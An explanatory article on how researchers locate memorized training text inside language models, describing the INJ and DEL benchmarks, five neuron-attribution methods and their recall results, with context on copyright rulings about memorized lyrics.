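# Benchmarks of methods for locating memorized sequences in language models

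## What does it mean to locate a memorized sequence?

Language models can reproduce parts of their training text, sometimes word for word. Researchers have several methods for finding which of a model's internal components produce such a passage, and a few benchmarks test whether those methods identify the right components.

GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues Robert Frost's poem "The Road Not Taken" without an error when given its opening. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, collected 105 such passages from GPT2-XL, including the MIT License (a standard text that accompanies much open-source software), the signs of the zodiac in order and a journalist's email address. Larger models can reproduce much longer texts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces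 of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, extracted a near-perfect copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, using only the first few words of the first chapter as a prompt.

Interest in where memorized text sits in a model is partly practical. People whose private details a model gives out want them removed, preferably without retraining the model. Copyright holders have gone to court over memorized text. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that the lyrics of nine German songs were physically fixed in OpenAI's models, and that this alone counts as reproduction under copyright law, according to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*. The ruling is not final. *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the case as pending at the higher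 court. Britain's High Court had just held the opposite, that a model's weights contain no copies, in a case against the image-generation company Stability AI, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*.

Neither dispute depended on which weights hold the text. Location would start to matter when a court chose a remedy. Copyright law allows courts to order the destruction of infringing material, and Cooper and colleagues note that this could mean destroying the model itself. Removing one song from the weights would be a much milder remedy, if there were a reliable way to do it. Researchers who study how neural networks store information also want to know the location for its own sake.

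### Memorized sequences

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To test for memorization, researchers split a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, prompt the model with the prefix, and compare its output with the suffix. The passage is a memorized sequence if the model reproduces the suffix exactly or almost exactly.

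How closely a model's output must match the true text to count as memorized is a matter of convention. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, gave the model a 50-token prefix and required it to reproduce the next 50 tokens exactly. By that rule GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, had memorized 442 of 13,450 paragraphs, including a Major League Baseball trademark notice. For Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, Chang and colleagues used a 32-token prefix and a 48-token suffix, and allowed the output to differ from the true text by up to 20 characters. Results based on exact matching can be hard to reproduce. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, drew sequences from a published list of exactly memorized ones and failed to confirm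 10 to 20 percent of them. They suspect the cause is small numerical differences between their hardware and software and the original set-up.

The result also depends on how the model generates the suffix. In greedy decoding it takes the most probable token, appends it to the prompt, and repeats. Every token then depends on the model's own earlier output, so one error can derail the rest. Teacher forcing prevents this. The tester supplies the true preceding tokens at every position and checks only whether the next token comes out right:

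$$\hat{s}_t = \arg\max_{w} P(w \mid p, s_{<t})$$

Here $p$ is the prefix, $s_{<t}$ are the true suffix tokens before position $t$, and $\hat{s}_t$ is the model's most probable token at that position. Greedy decoding uses the same formula with the model's own output in place of $s_{<t}$. If a model gets the third of 48 suffix tokens wrong, it can still score 47 out of 48 under teacher forcing, but under greedy decoding the rest of its output may also differ from the true suffix.

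This makes teacher forcing the more generous measure. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used it to screen the training text of the open model OLMo-7B and found 6,831 candidate passages. Only 634 of them passed when the model had to generate the continuation by itself. That drop somewhat overstates the difference between the two measures, because the required textual overlap score also rose from 0.5 to 0.75.

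Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each correct token, so a model that assigns every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. GPT2-XL has a perplexity of about 10 on a general sample of text. Researchers track perplexity on ordinary text to see whether changing a model has harmed its general performance.

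Memorized passages have far lower perplexity. Cooper and colleagues calculate that even if a model gives every token in a 50-token suffix a probability of 90 percent (a perplexity of 1.11), random sampling would produce that suffix only about once in 200 attempts ($0.9^{50} \approx 0.5\%$). A model that often produces a long passage exactly has almost certainly memorized it.

Memorizing a passage differs from knowing a fact. A model that has learned the capital of Ireland should answer "Dublin" however the question is worded. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used this property to search for facts. They wrote each fact as several differently worded prompts and kept only the components that most of the prompts shared, on the theory that the others related to phrasing. This filter doesn't work for a licence text, because the model has memorized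 the phrasing itself. In one paragraph that Stoehr and colleagues tested, replacing the single word "email" in the prefix with a random token reduced the number of correct tokens from 50 to 5, although the word was about 20 tokens before the suffix. This case was extreme, and on average memorized paragraphs withstood such replacements better than other text did. Memorized passages are also longer than facts, which can often be given in one word, while a suffix has dozens of tokens. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) argues that a memorized paragraph cannot be reduced to a single encoding at one point in the model.

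### Neurons, and what removing one does

All the models above are transformers. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token position to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Each layer adds its output to a running vector for the position, and after the last layer the model converts that vector into token probabilities.

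A feed-forward layer does its work in two steps. It multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$ and applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$, which gives a list of numbers $h$. Then it multiplies $h$ by a second matrix $V$:

$$h = \sigma(Wx), \qquad o = Vh = \sum_i h_i v_i$$

In the sum on the right, each $v_i$ is a column of $V$ and stays the same for every input. The coefficient $h_i$ changes with the input and determines how much of $v_i$ is added to the output. A neuron is one hidden unit, with activation $h_i$ and output vector $v_i$. GPT2-XL has 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 layers, or 307,200 in total, and the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters has 524,288.

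Each term of the sum raises or lowers the probability of particular tokens. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) showed that adding $h_i v_i$ multiplies the probability of a token $w$, before rescaling, by $\exp(e_w \cdot h_i v_i)$, where $e_w$ is the vector that represents $w$ in the model's vocabulary. A positive dot product makes the token more likely and a negative one less likely.

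Ablation means setting $h_i$ to zero while the model runs. The term $h_i v_i$ drops out of the sum and the layer's other terms stay as they were. (The benchmark papers also call this dropout, a name it shares with a training technique that switches off neurons at random.)

A toy layer with three neurons shows the effect. Suppose the prompt is "Two roads diverged in a yellow", the only candidates for the next word are "wood" and "field", and the two coordinates of the layer's output are the scores of those two words. Let the activations be 2, 1 and 0.5, and the output vectors (1.5, 0), (0.5, 1) and (−1, 2). Then

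$$o = 2\,(1.5,\,0) + 1\,(0.5,\,1) + 0.5\,(-1,\,2) = (3,\,2)$$

"Wood" wins by one point, which works out to a probability of 73 percent. Ablating the neurons one at a time gives the following:

| Ablated neuron | Output (wood, field) | Probability of "wood" |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 2) | 73% |
| Neuron 1 | (0, 2) | 12% |
| Neuron 2 | (2.5, 1) | 82% |
| Neuron 3 | (3.5, 1) | 92% |

The memorized word depends on neuron 1; the other two neurons made it less likely. But the ablation applies to every prompt, so if a sentence about carpentry also strongly activates neuron 1, "wood" becomes less likely there too, which is collateral damage. Prompts for which neuron 1's activation is already zero are unaffected.

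Real models rarely work this simply. In an example from Hakimi and colleagues, ablating a neuron they had singled out did not change the model's continuation of the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*. Thousands of other neurons add to the score of the same token, and later layers still compute with what remains after the ablation.

### Why the search began in feed-forward layers

Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that each row of $W$ in these layers is a key that detects a pattern in the preceding text, and that the matching output vector is a value that favours the tokens likely to come next. To test this, they sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and had graduate students examine the 25 text fragments that activated each key most. The students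 found a recurring pattern for every key, such as fragments that end in a range of times.

The evidence on values was weaker. In the upper layers, the token a value favoured most matched the next token in its key's strongest example in up to 3.5 percent of cases. That is well above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance, but far below what a lookup table would give. A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron. Even so, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still starts from the key-value description.

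Dai and colleagues then looked for the neurons behind particular facts. They worked with BERT, an older Google model that fills in blanks, and found about four "knowledge neurons" per fact. Setting these to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, while doing the same to neurons chosen only for their high activation changed it by just 1.5 percent. This is decent evidence for single blanks in one model. Chang and colleagues applied the idea to whole passages. They also kept the restriction to feed-forward layers, an assumption they list among their limitations.

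The assumption looks weaker now than it did in 2023. Stoehr and colleagues found memorization spread over many components of GPT-Neo, but one attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer, stood out. *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution* (2025) reports that bypassing single attention modules reduced verbatim reproduction. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) reports that removing attention heads reduced it by 44 to 94 percent.

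The result hardest to reconcile with the assumption that feed-forward layers store memorized text comes from Eichin and colleagues, who traced how memorization develops during the training of the Pythia models. Learning specific to memorized sequences was strongest in the feed-forward layers. But when they stopped the models from reproducing these sequences by setting the most influential individual parameters to zero, most of those parameters were in attention layers. In models of up to a billion parameters, intervening on one attention head was enough. Feed-forward layers may still hold much of the text, with attention supplying the cue that brings it out, but these experiments do not settle that. Even so, a method that searches only feed-forward layers may find only part of the mechanism.

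### The missing answer key

Localization means identifying the components of a model that are responsible for some behaviour. For memorized sequences, Chang and colleagues define a localization method as one that takes a model, a sequence and a percentage $k$, gives every neuron an attribution score, and selects the top $k$ percent of neurons in each layer. The score is meant to measure how much the neuron matters for reproducing that sequence. With $k$ at 0.5, the method selects 32 of the 6,400 neurons in a layer of GPT2-XL. The search excludes some components that the model could not produce the passage without, such as the vectors that represent input and output tokens. The model uses these vectors for every text, so finding them would reveal nothing specific to Frost's poem.

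Any scoring rule, even a random one, will produce a top half percent of neurons, but it is hard to tell whether those neurons are the right ones. Training adjusts the model's weights repeatedly on large batches of unrelated text and leaves no record of which weights ended up carrying which passage, so nobody has a list of the true neurons to check a method's selection against. Earlier work often relied on indirect evidence, such as whether editing the selected location changed the output, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) warns that a successful edit does not by itself validate the location.

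Chang and colleagues proposed two benchmarks for methods that locate memorized sequences. The INJ benchmark trains a new sequence into a small, randomly chosen set of output vectors while keeping the rest of the model frozen. The experimenters therefore know the location and can count how much of it a method finds, but the injected memory may not resemble those formed in pretraining. The DEL benchmark uses a sequence that the model memorized in ordinary pretraining, ablates the neurons a method selects, and measures how much of the sequence is lost and what other damage this does. It has to judge a method by these effects because the sequence's true location is unknown.

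## How does each method pick the neurons?

Chang and colleagues compared five localization methods: Zero-Out, Activations, integrated gradients, Slimming and Hard Concrete. The methods differ only in how they compute the attribution score. All five score whole neurons, while some later methods score individual weights.

Zero-Out, Slimming and Hard Concrete use the memorization loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the suffix:

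$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(s_t \mid p, s_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the whole sequence, $p$ is its prefix, and $s_t$ is the token at position $t$ of a suffix with $T$ tokens. With teacher forcing, a single run of the model yields all $T$ probabilities. The loss is zero if the model gives each suffix token a probability of 100 percent, 0.11 at 90 percent, and 0.69 at 50 percent. The loss equals the logarithm of the model's perplexity on the suffix.

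The loss reflects changes in token probabilities that are too small to alter the output. If a token's probability falls from 99 to 60 percent, its term in the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.51, but it is still the most probable token. Slimming and Hard Concrete need a loss that varies smoothly because they use gradient descent, which lowers the loss through many small adjustments.

However, averaging the loss over the suffix can give the same score to neurons with different effects on recall. In a 48-token suffix where every token has a probability of 90 percent, removing a neuron raises the average loss by 0.14 whether it cuts one token to 0.1 percent or lowers every token to 78 percent. The model no longer reproduces the passage exactly in the first case, while greedy decoding still gives the same text in the second.

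Each method selects the same percentage of neurons in every layer, so only the order of the scores within a layer matters, and the five scores can use different units. Chang and colleagues also tried ranking all the model's neurons together. Every method gave larger scores to neurons in the bottom layers, so this ranking picked hardly any from the upper layers. Selecting within each layer avoids that problem, but a layer with little influence on the passage then contributes as many neurons as any other.

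### Zero-Out

Zero-Out ablates neurons one at a time and records how much each ablation raises the loss:

$$A(i) = \ell_{\setminus i}(x) - \ell(x)$$

$A(i)$ is the attribution score of neuron $i$, and $\ell_{\setminus i}(x)$ is the loss without that neuron. The experimenter measures the intact model's loss, sets one neuron's activation to zero, runs the model again and subtracts the original loss from the new one. The experimenter then restores the neuron and repeats this for the next. A high score means the model predicts the suffix much worse without the neuron. Neurons with negative scores rank near the bottom because the model predicts the suffix better without them.

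Zero-Out is similar to occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013) applied to image classifiers in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They covered one part of an image at a time with a grey square and measured how the network's activations changed, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes. Zero-Out does the same to neurons instead of parts of an image.

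This is the most direct of the five scores because it measures the effect of actually removing a neuron, including how every later layer responds. But it measures only single removals, and the benchmark removes many neurons together.

The effects of removing neurons one at a time need not sum to the effect of removing them together, especially when the model is very confident. Suppose the correct token leads its only rival by 8 points, giving it a probability of 99.97 percent, and two neurons contribute 4 points each. Removing one neuron leaves a lead of 4 points and a probability of 98.2 percent. The loss rises by only about 0.018, which is that neuron's score. Removing both eliminates the lead, lowers the probability to 50 percent and raises the loss by 0.69, nearly twenty times the sum of the two scores. Models are most confident on memorized passages, so Zero-Out is likely to underrate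 neurons that support the same token.

Testing combinations would solve this, but there are too many of them. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that a complete account of $n$ components would take $2^n$ runs of the model.

### Activations

The Activations method measures how much each neuron adds to its layer's output while the model predicts the suffix:

$$A(i) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |h_{i,t}| \, \lVert v_i \rVert$$

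Here $h_{i,t}$ is the neuron's activation when the model predicts suffix token $t$, and $\lVert v_i \rVert$ is the length of the neuron's output vector. The product $|h_{i,t}| \, \lVert v_i \rVert$ is the length of the vector that the neuron contributes at that position. The formula builds on Geva and colleagues' description of a layer's output as a sum of such contributions. The method needs only one run of the model to get all the activations, followed by multiplication and averaging.

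A neuron with a high score contributes a lot to the output, but the contribution may not help the memorized text. Whether it helps a token depends on its direction. Suppose the correct token's vector is (1, 0), and three neurons contribute (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 3). All three contributions have length 3, so the neurons get the same score. But (3, 0) makes the token more likely, (−3, 0) makes it less likely, and (0, 3) doesn't change the token's score.

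Neurons that are active on nearly all text are a further problem, because they contribute a lot during the memorized suffix but also everywhere else. Dai and colleagues encountered this when they used the raw activation, without the length factor, as a baseline in their search for facts in BERT. The neurons it selected had an average activation of 2.47 on texts about the fact and 2.24 on random texts. For neurons selected with integrated gradients, the averages were 0.49 and −0.02. The baseline also often chose the same neurons for different facts. It picked about four per fact, and two facts of different types (such as a capital city and a birthplace) shared 1.92 of them on average, compared with 0.09 for integrated gradients.

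That test used single facts in an older kind of model, and the length factor might change the ranking somewhat. But the length factor would not remove the problem, because a neuron that is always active can also have a long output vector.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast a model's output changes when one quantity inside the model changes slightly. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all neurons, which makes them convenient attribution scores. However, a gradient can miss a neuron's effect because it only describes small changes around the current activation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this problem with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though changing $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

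Gradients shrink as a model memorizes a token more firmly, because the gradient of the token's probability $P$ with respect to the token's own score is $P(1-P)$. This is 0.25 at a probability of 50 percent but only about 0.01 at 99 percent.

Integrated gradients deals with flat regions by averaging the gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual value, then multiplying by the distance between them. In the example above, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output.

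Sundararajan and colleagues designed the method to explain which inputs, such as pixels or words, lead to a prediction. Dai and colleagues applied it to feed-forward neurons in their work on knowledge neurons, and Chang and colleagues extended it from a single blank to a whole suffix. For each suffix token, the experimenter replaces the activations $h_t$ of one layer with a scaled-down copy, $\alpha h_t$, and raises $\alpha$ from 0 to 1:

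$$\mathrm{IG}_i(h_t) = h_{i,t}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P_t(\alpha h_t)}{\partial h_{i,t}}\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{h_{i,t}}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20}\frac{\partial P_t\!\left(\tfrac{j}{20}h_t\right)}{\partial h_{i,t}}, \qquad A(i) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{IG}_i(h_t)$$

$P_t(\cdot)$ is the probability of the correct token $s_t$ when the layer has the activations in the brackets. The experimenter approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at 20 evenly spaced points, then multiplies by the neuron's activation. The final score is the mean over the suffix.

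Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 percent of the true integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Chang and colleagues tried 20 to 300 steps, saw no improvement from using more, and chose 20.

A high score means that the correct tokens became more probable as the layer rose to full strength, and that the neuron accounts for a large part of the gain. The scores of all neurons in a layer add up to the difference between the token's probability with the layer at full strength and its probability with the layer's neurons at zero. (With 20 steps this is only approximately true.)

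The formula that Dai and colleagues published differs in that it scales only the neuron under study from zero to its actual value and leaves the others unchanged. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the score then equals the drop in probability from ablating that neuron alone, which is the Zero-Out score with probability in place of log probability. The advantages of scaling the whole layer together are that each gradient computation serves every neuron in the layer, and that a neuron can get credit for a contribution the others would cover if it alone were missing.

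However, that credit depends on a convention. For example, a function might return the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because it stays the smaller one along the whole straight path. Another established rule, which averages over the possible orders of switching the inputs on, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective". Mathematicians have since derived the straight path from several sets of axioms, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each derivation fixes the path and the class of permitted methods in advance.

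The zero baseline is also less natural for neurons than for images. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with no signal and an output near zero, such as a black image. When one layer is set to zero, the rest of the model still works and may still predict the right token. The scores then divide up only the small part of the probability that depends on this layer. Some of the gradients also come from states that never occur in normal use, such as one layer running at 30 percent strength.

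Finally, integrated gradients measures probability rather than the memorization loss. Lowering a token's probability from 50 percent to 0.01 percent changes the probability only slightly more than lowering it to 1 percent, but it raises the token's loss by 8.5 instead of 3.9.

### Slimming

Slimming and Hard Concrete come from network pruning, which makes neural networks smaller by removing unnecessary parts. Both train a mask that multiplies each neuron's activation by a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts these numbers while the model's weights stay fixed.

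Slimming is based on a method that Liu, Li and colleagues (2017) developed for image classifiers in *Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming*. They attached a scaling factor to each channel (a group of units that detect the same feature), penalized large factors during training, and removed the channels whose factors ended up small. After they removed 70 percent of the channels in one network and retrained the rest, the error rate was 6.20 percent, slightly below the original 6.34.

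For localization, the goal is to reproduce one sequence instead of classifying images. Slimming looks for the mask values $m_i$ that minimize

$$\ell(x; m) + \lambda\sum_i |m_i|, \qquad 0 \le m_i \le 1$$

where the sum runs over the neurons of all layers and $\ell(x; m)$ is the memorization loss of the masked model. The sum of absolute values is called an L1 penalty, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight against the loss.

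Every mask value starts at 1, which leaves the model unchanged. In each training step, the experimenter runs the masked model on the sequence, computes the gradient of the whole expression, adjusts the mask values slightly to lower it, and clips them to the range from 0 to 1. After training, each neuron's score is its mask value, $A(i) = m_i$. A high score means that turning the neuron down would raise the loss by more than it would lower the penalty.

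Unlike Zero-Out, Slimming evaluates each neuron while many others are partly or fully off. If two neurons support the same token and one is turned off, the token depends more on the other, and the next gradient reflects that dependence.

Liu and colleagues warn that scaling factors can lose their meaning if the network can compensate for them. For example, halving a factor and doubling the weights next to it lowers the penalty without changing the network's output. The localization version prevents this by keeping the weights fixed, and its upper limit of 1 stops the mask from amplifying other neurons instead. Clipping at zero also helps because it can set unwanted factors to exactly zero. Bui, Xue and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Proximal Algorithm for Network Slimming* that network slimming needs a cut-off because ordinary gradient training with an L1 penalty makes these factors small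 but not exactly zero.

The main weakness of an L1 penalty is that it also shrinks the values of useful neurons. Suppose that turning one neuron down to $m$ raises the loss by $0.5(1-m)^2$, and that $\lambda$ is 0.3. Leaving the neuron fully on adds 0.3 in penalty, and turning it off adds 0.5 in loss. The total is smallest at $m = 0.7$, where it is 0.255, so the neuron ends up at 70 percent strength even though full strength would predict the text better.

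A mask with many values between 0 and 1 describes a model in which many neurons run at partial strength, but the ablation test turns each neuron fully on or off. A neuron that is useful at 0.4 may be dispensable or essential in that test, and its mask value doesn't show which. Neurons can also tie at either end of the range. If $\lambda$ is too small, many neurons stay at 1 and the method cannot rank them. If $\lambda$ is too large, fewer neurons stay above zero than the method must select, so it fills the remaining places with neurons tied at zero.

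### Hard Concrete

Hard Concrete replaces the L1 penalty with an L0 penalty, which counts open neurons by adding the same amount for every nonzero mask value. In the example above, the penalty would be 0.3 at any strength other than zero, so turning the neuron down to 0.7 wouldn't lower it. The best choice would be to leave the neuron fully on, for a total of 0.3, since closing it would still give a total of 0.5.

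Gradient descent can't optimize a count. A count stays constant until a value reaches zero and then jumps, so its gradient doesn't show which way to adjust the values. Trying every on-off combination is also impossible, because the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model has $2^{524{,}288}$ of them.

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, solved this by making the mask random. Each training step draws a new mask value for each neuron, and training adjusts the odds of the draw. The odds and the expected number of open neurons both change smoothly. The researchers used the method to shrink image classifiers. In a small network for handwritten digits, it reduced the inputs from 784 to 219 and the first hidden layer from 300 neurons to 214, with an error rate of 1.4 percent.

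To draw a mask value for neuron $i$, the method takes a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$\hat m_i = \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{u_i}{1-u_i} + a_i\right)\right), \qquad \bar m_i = \min\bigl(1,\ \max(0,\ 1.2\,\hat m_i - 0.1)\bigr)$$

The learned number is $a_i$. A large $a_i$ makes the neuron likely to be open, and a strongly negative one makes it likely to be closed. The sigmoid function's output is always between 0 and 1 but never reaches either, so $\hat m_i$ alone could not switch a neuron fully on or off. The second formula fixes this by stretching the range to −0.1 to 1.1, then setting everything below 0 to 0 and everything above 1 to 1.

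The following table gives the mask value for three random draws, with the temperature $\beta$ at 2/3, the setting that Louizos and colleagues used:

| Learned number $a_i$ | $u_i = 0.1$ | $u_i = 0.5$ | $u_i = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 1 | 1 |

The temperature determines how often a draw lands between 0 and 1. For a neuron with $a_i = 0$, about a third of the draws are exactly 0 or 1 at a temperature of 2/3, nearly half at 0.5, and 88 percent at 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, the share of draws that are exactly 0 or 1 approaches 100 percent. That would match the on-off test perfectly, but training would stop working because a mask value clipped to 0 or 1 passes on no gradient. The temperature has to be low enough to make most draws clearly on or off, but high enough to leave some gradient.

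Chang and colleagues train the numbers $a_i$ to minimize

$$\ell(x; \bar m) + \lambda\sum_i \operatorname{sigmoid}(a_i + 2.4\,\beta)$$

Each term of the sum is the probability that a neuron's mask value is not zero, so the sum is the expected number of open neurons. The factor 2.4 is the natural logarithm of 11, which comes from the stretched range. Each training step draws new random numbers for all neurons, runs the masked model on the sequence and adjusts every $a_i$. After training, the score is $A(i) = \operatorname{sigmoid}(a_i)$, with no random draws.

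A high score means that training kept the neuron on in most draws, because the suffix became less predictable in draws that turned it off. Other neurons were switching on and off at the same time, so the score reflects how much the neuron matters across many combinations. Slimming's on-off mismatch is much smaller with this method, though it doesn't vanish at any workable temperature. However, the draws are random, so two training runs on the same sequence may produce somewhat different rankings, and there are more settings to choose.

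### From keeping a sequence to erasing it

Slimming and Hard Concrete both search for a small set of neurons that is sufficient for the model to reproduce the sequence. The DEL benchmark then tests whether those neurons are necessary by switching them off and leaving all the others on.

The neurons that a mask keeps can differ from those whose removal would erase the memorized text. Suppose two neurons can each supply the same token without the other. The penalty applies to each neuron the mask keeps, so training tends to keep one and close the other. The benchmark then runs the model without the mask and ablates the neuron that the mask kept, but the other neuron is on again and can still supply the token. The method has found a neuron that carries the memorized text, but ablating it has little effect. The INJ benchmark only compares the selected neurons with the planted ones, so it involves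 no such switch from keeping neurons to ablating them.

A mask can also keep neurons that have nothing to do with memorization. To reproduce Frost's poem with few neurons, the model still needs the ones that handle English spelling and grammar. Masking them out would raise the loss on the poem, so the mask keeps them and they get high scores, but ablating them would also make the model worse on other text.

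The objective has no term that would prevent this, and the same is true of the other three methods. All five formulas use only the target sequence and don't compare a neuron's role in it with its role in other text, so they can't distinguish neurons specific to one poem from neurons involved in every poem.

### Running time and settings

Chang and colleagues timed the five methods on one memorized sequence, using the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and a single RTX A6000 graphics card. The last column below multiplies their times by 500, the approximate number of sequences in the DEL benchmark for this model.

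| Method | Work for one sequence | One sequence | 500 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | One run of the model | 0.3 seconds | 2.5 minutes |
| Slimming | Training a mask | 12 seconds | 1.7 hours |
| Hard Concrete | Training a random mask | 1 minute | 8 hours |
| Integrated gradients | 20 gradients per token and layer | 43 minutes | 15 days |
| Zero-Out | One run per neuron | 8.5 hours | 177 days |

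Zero-Out needs a separate run for each of 524,288 neurons, which takes about eight and a half hours at about 17 runs per second. Because of this computing time, Chang and colleagues excluded it from the DEL benchmark for this model. Integrated gradients needs 20 steps for each of the 48 suffix tokens in each of 32 layers, or 30,720 gradient computations. Training a mask takes much less compute because each step updates the values of all neurons together.

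The times for the two masks don't include tuning. Zero-Out and Activations have no settings to tune, and integrated gradients has only the number of steps to set. Slimming needs a learning rate, a number of passes over the sequence and a value for $\lambda$. Hard Concrete needs all of these plus a temperature and a starting value for $a_i$. Chang and colleagues report that both masks are sensitive to these choices. Trying 100 combinations of settings on five sequences would take 500 training runs, or about eight hours for Hard Concrete.

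Arora and colleagues list heavy tuning and unstable training as general weaknesses of learned masks, and their own method drops the sparsity penalty. Tuning a mask for memorized text also requires a way to tell whether a setting is good. Chang and colleagues set aside five sequences from each dataset and kept the settings that scored best on them. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but it gives the masks an advantage over Zero-Out and Activations, which could not be fitted to the test in this way. Someone who wants to use a mask to remove a private address from a model would first need comparable sequences to tune it on and a way to measure success.

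## Can the methods find a sequence planted in known weights?

For the INJ (short for "injection") benchmark, Chang and colleagues used sentences defining things that became prominent in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models were trained on text released before that year, so they had never seen the sentences or learned the definitions.

### How INJ plants a sentence

There are 156 definitions. For each one, the experimenters go through the same steps:

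1. They start with a fresh copy of the pretrained model.
2. They pick 1 percent or 0.1 percent of the feed-forward output vectors at random, drawing from all layers together.
3. They train only these vectors on the definition, with the same loss as in pretraining, and keep every other weight fixed.
4. They stop when the loss falls below 0.05.
5. They run a localization method on the edited model. It scores every neuron and selects the top $k$ percent in each layer.
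6. They count how many of the planted neurons are among those selected.

A loss of 0.05 means that the model gives each correct token a probability of about 95 percent (as a geometric mean). The sentence is then so firmly memorized that the prefix can be a single token, with the rest of the definition as the suffix. Each output vector belongs to exactly one neuron, so the list of trained vectors is also a list of neurons. If $\Gamma$ is the set of planted neurons and $\hat\Gamma_k$ the set that the method selects, then

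$$\text{recall@}k\% = \frac{|\Gamma \cap \hat\Gamma_k|}{|\Gamma|}$$

The benchmark reports the average over all 156 sentences. Each sentence gets its own random set of neurons, so a method can't do well by favouring one part of the model. Choosing neurons at random gives an average recall of $k$ percent.

Chang and colleagues ran the test on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), GPT2-XL (1.5 billion) and two Pythia models (2.8 and 6.9 billion). They edited each model separately for each of 156 sentences at two planting ratios, producing 1,248 edited models. They did not run Zero-Out on the largest model.

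### What the methods found

The following table gives recall for sentences planted in 0.1 percent of the neurons. The first number in each cell is for when the method selects as many neurons as the sentence was planted in ($k = 0.1$), and the second is for when it selects five times as many ($k = 0.5$).

| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT2-XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56.4 / 93.7 | 47.5 / 68.0 | 48.5 / 86.7 | 46.4 / 82.3 |
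| Slimming | 58.9 / 94.4 | 35.4 / 69.5 | 48.3 / 73.9 | 48.5 / 71.0 |
| Zero-Out | 54.1 / 90.9 | 14.3 / 31.9 | 16.5 / 26.6 | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 53.5 / 84.8 | 13.8 / 29.7 | 18.0 / 30.2 | 29.3 / 39.6 |
| Activations | 11.1 / 51.5 | 7.5 / 30.6 | 21.6 / 52.5 | 34.0 / 59.5 |

All five methods do far better than random choice, which would find 0.1 and 0.5 percent. The two learned masks, Slimming and Hard Concrete, are clearly the best. Chang and colleagues compared each mask with integrated gradients in 24 settings (four models, two planting ratios, three values of $k$). Slimming was significantly better in all 24, and Hard Concrete in 23. The exception was GPT-2 small at the narrowest selection, where integrated gradients was only three points behind.

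On GPT-2 small, four of the five methods do about equally well. On the larger models, Zero-Out and integrated gradients lose most of their recall, while the masks lose much less. Size alone doesn't explain the results, because at $k = 0.5$ Hard Concrete does worst on GPT2-XL, which is smaller than either Pythia model.

Chang and colleagues rank Hard Concrete first, followed by Slimming, then Zero-Out and integrated gradients, with Activations last. Their results only partly support this ranking. On both Pythia models, Activations beats integrated gradients at every selection size when the planting ratio is 0.1 percent. On Pythia-6.9B, it finds 59.5 percent of the planted neurons, compared with 39.6 percent for integrated gradients, and takes a tiny fraction of the computing time.

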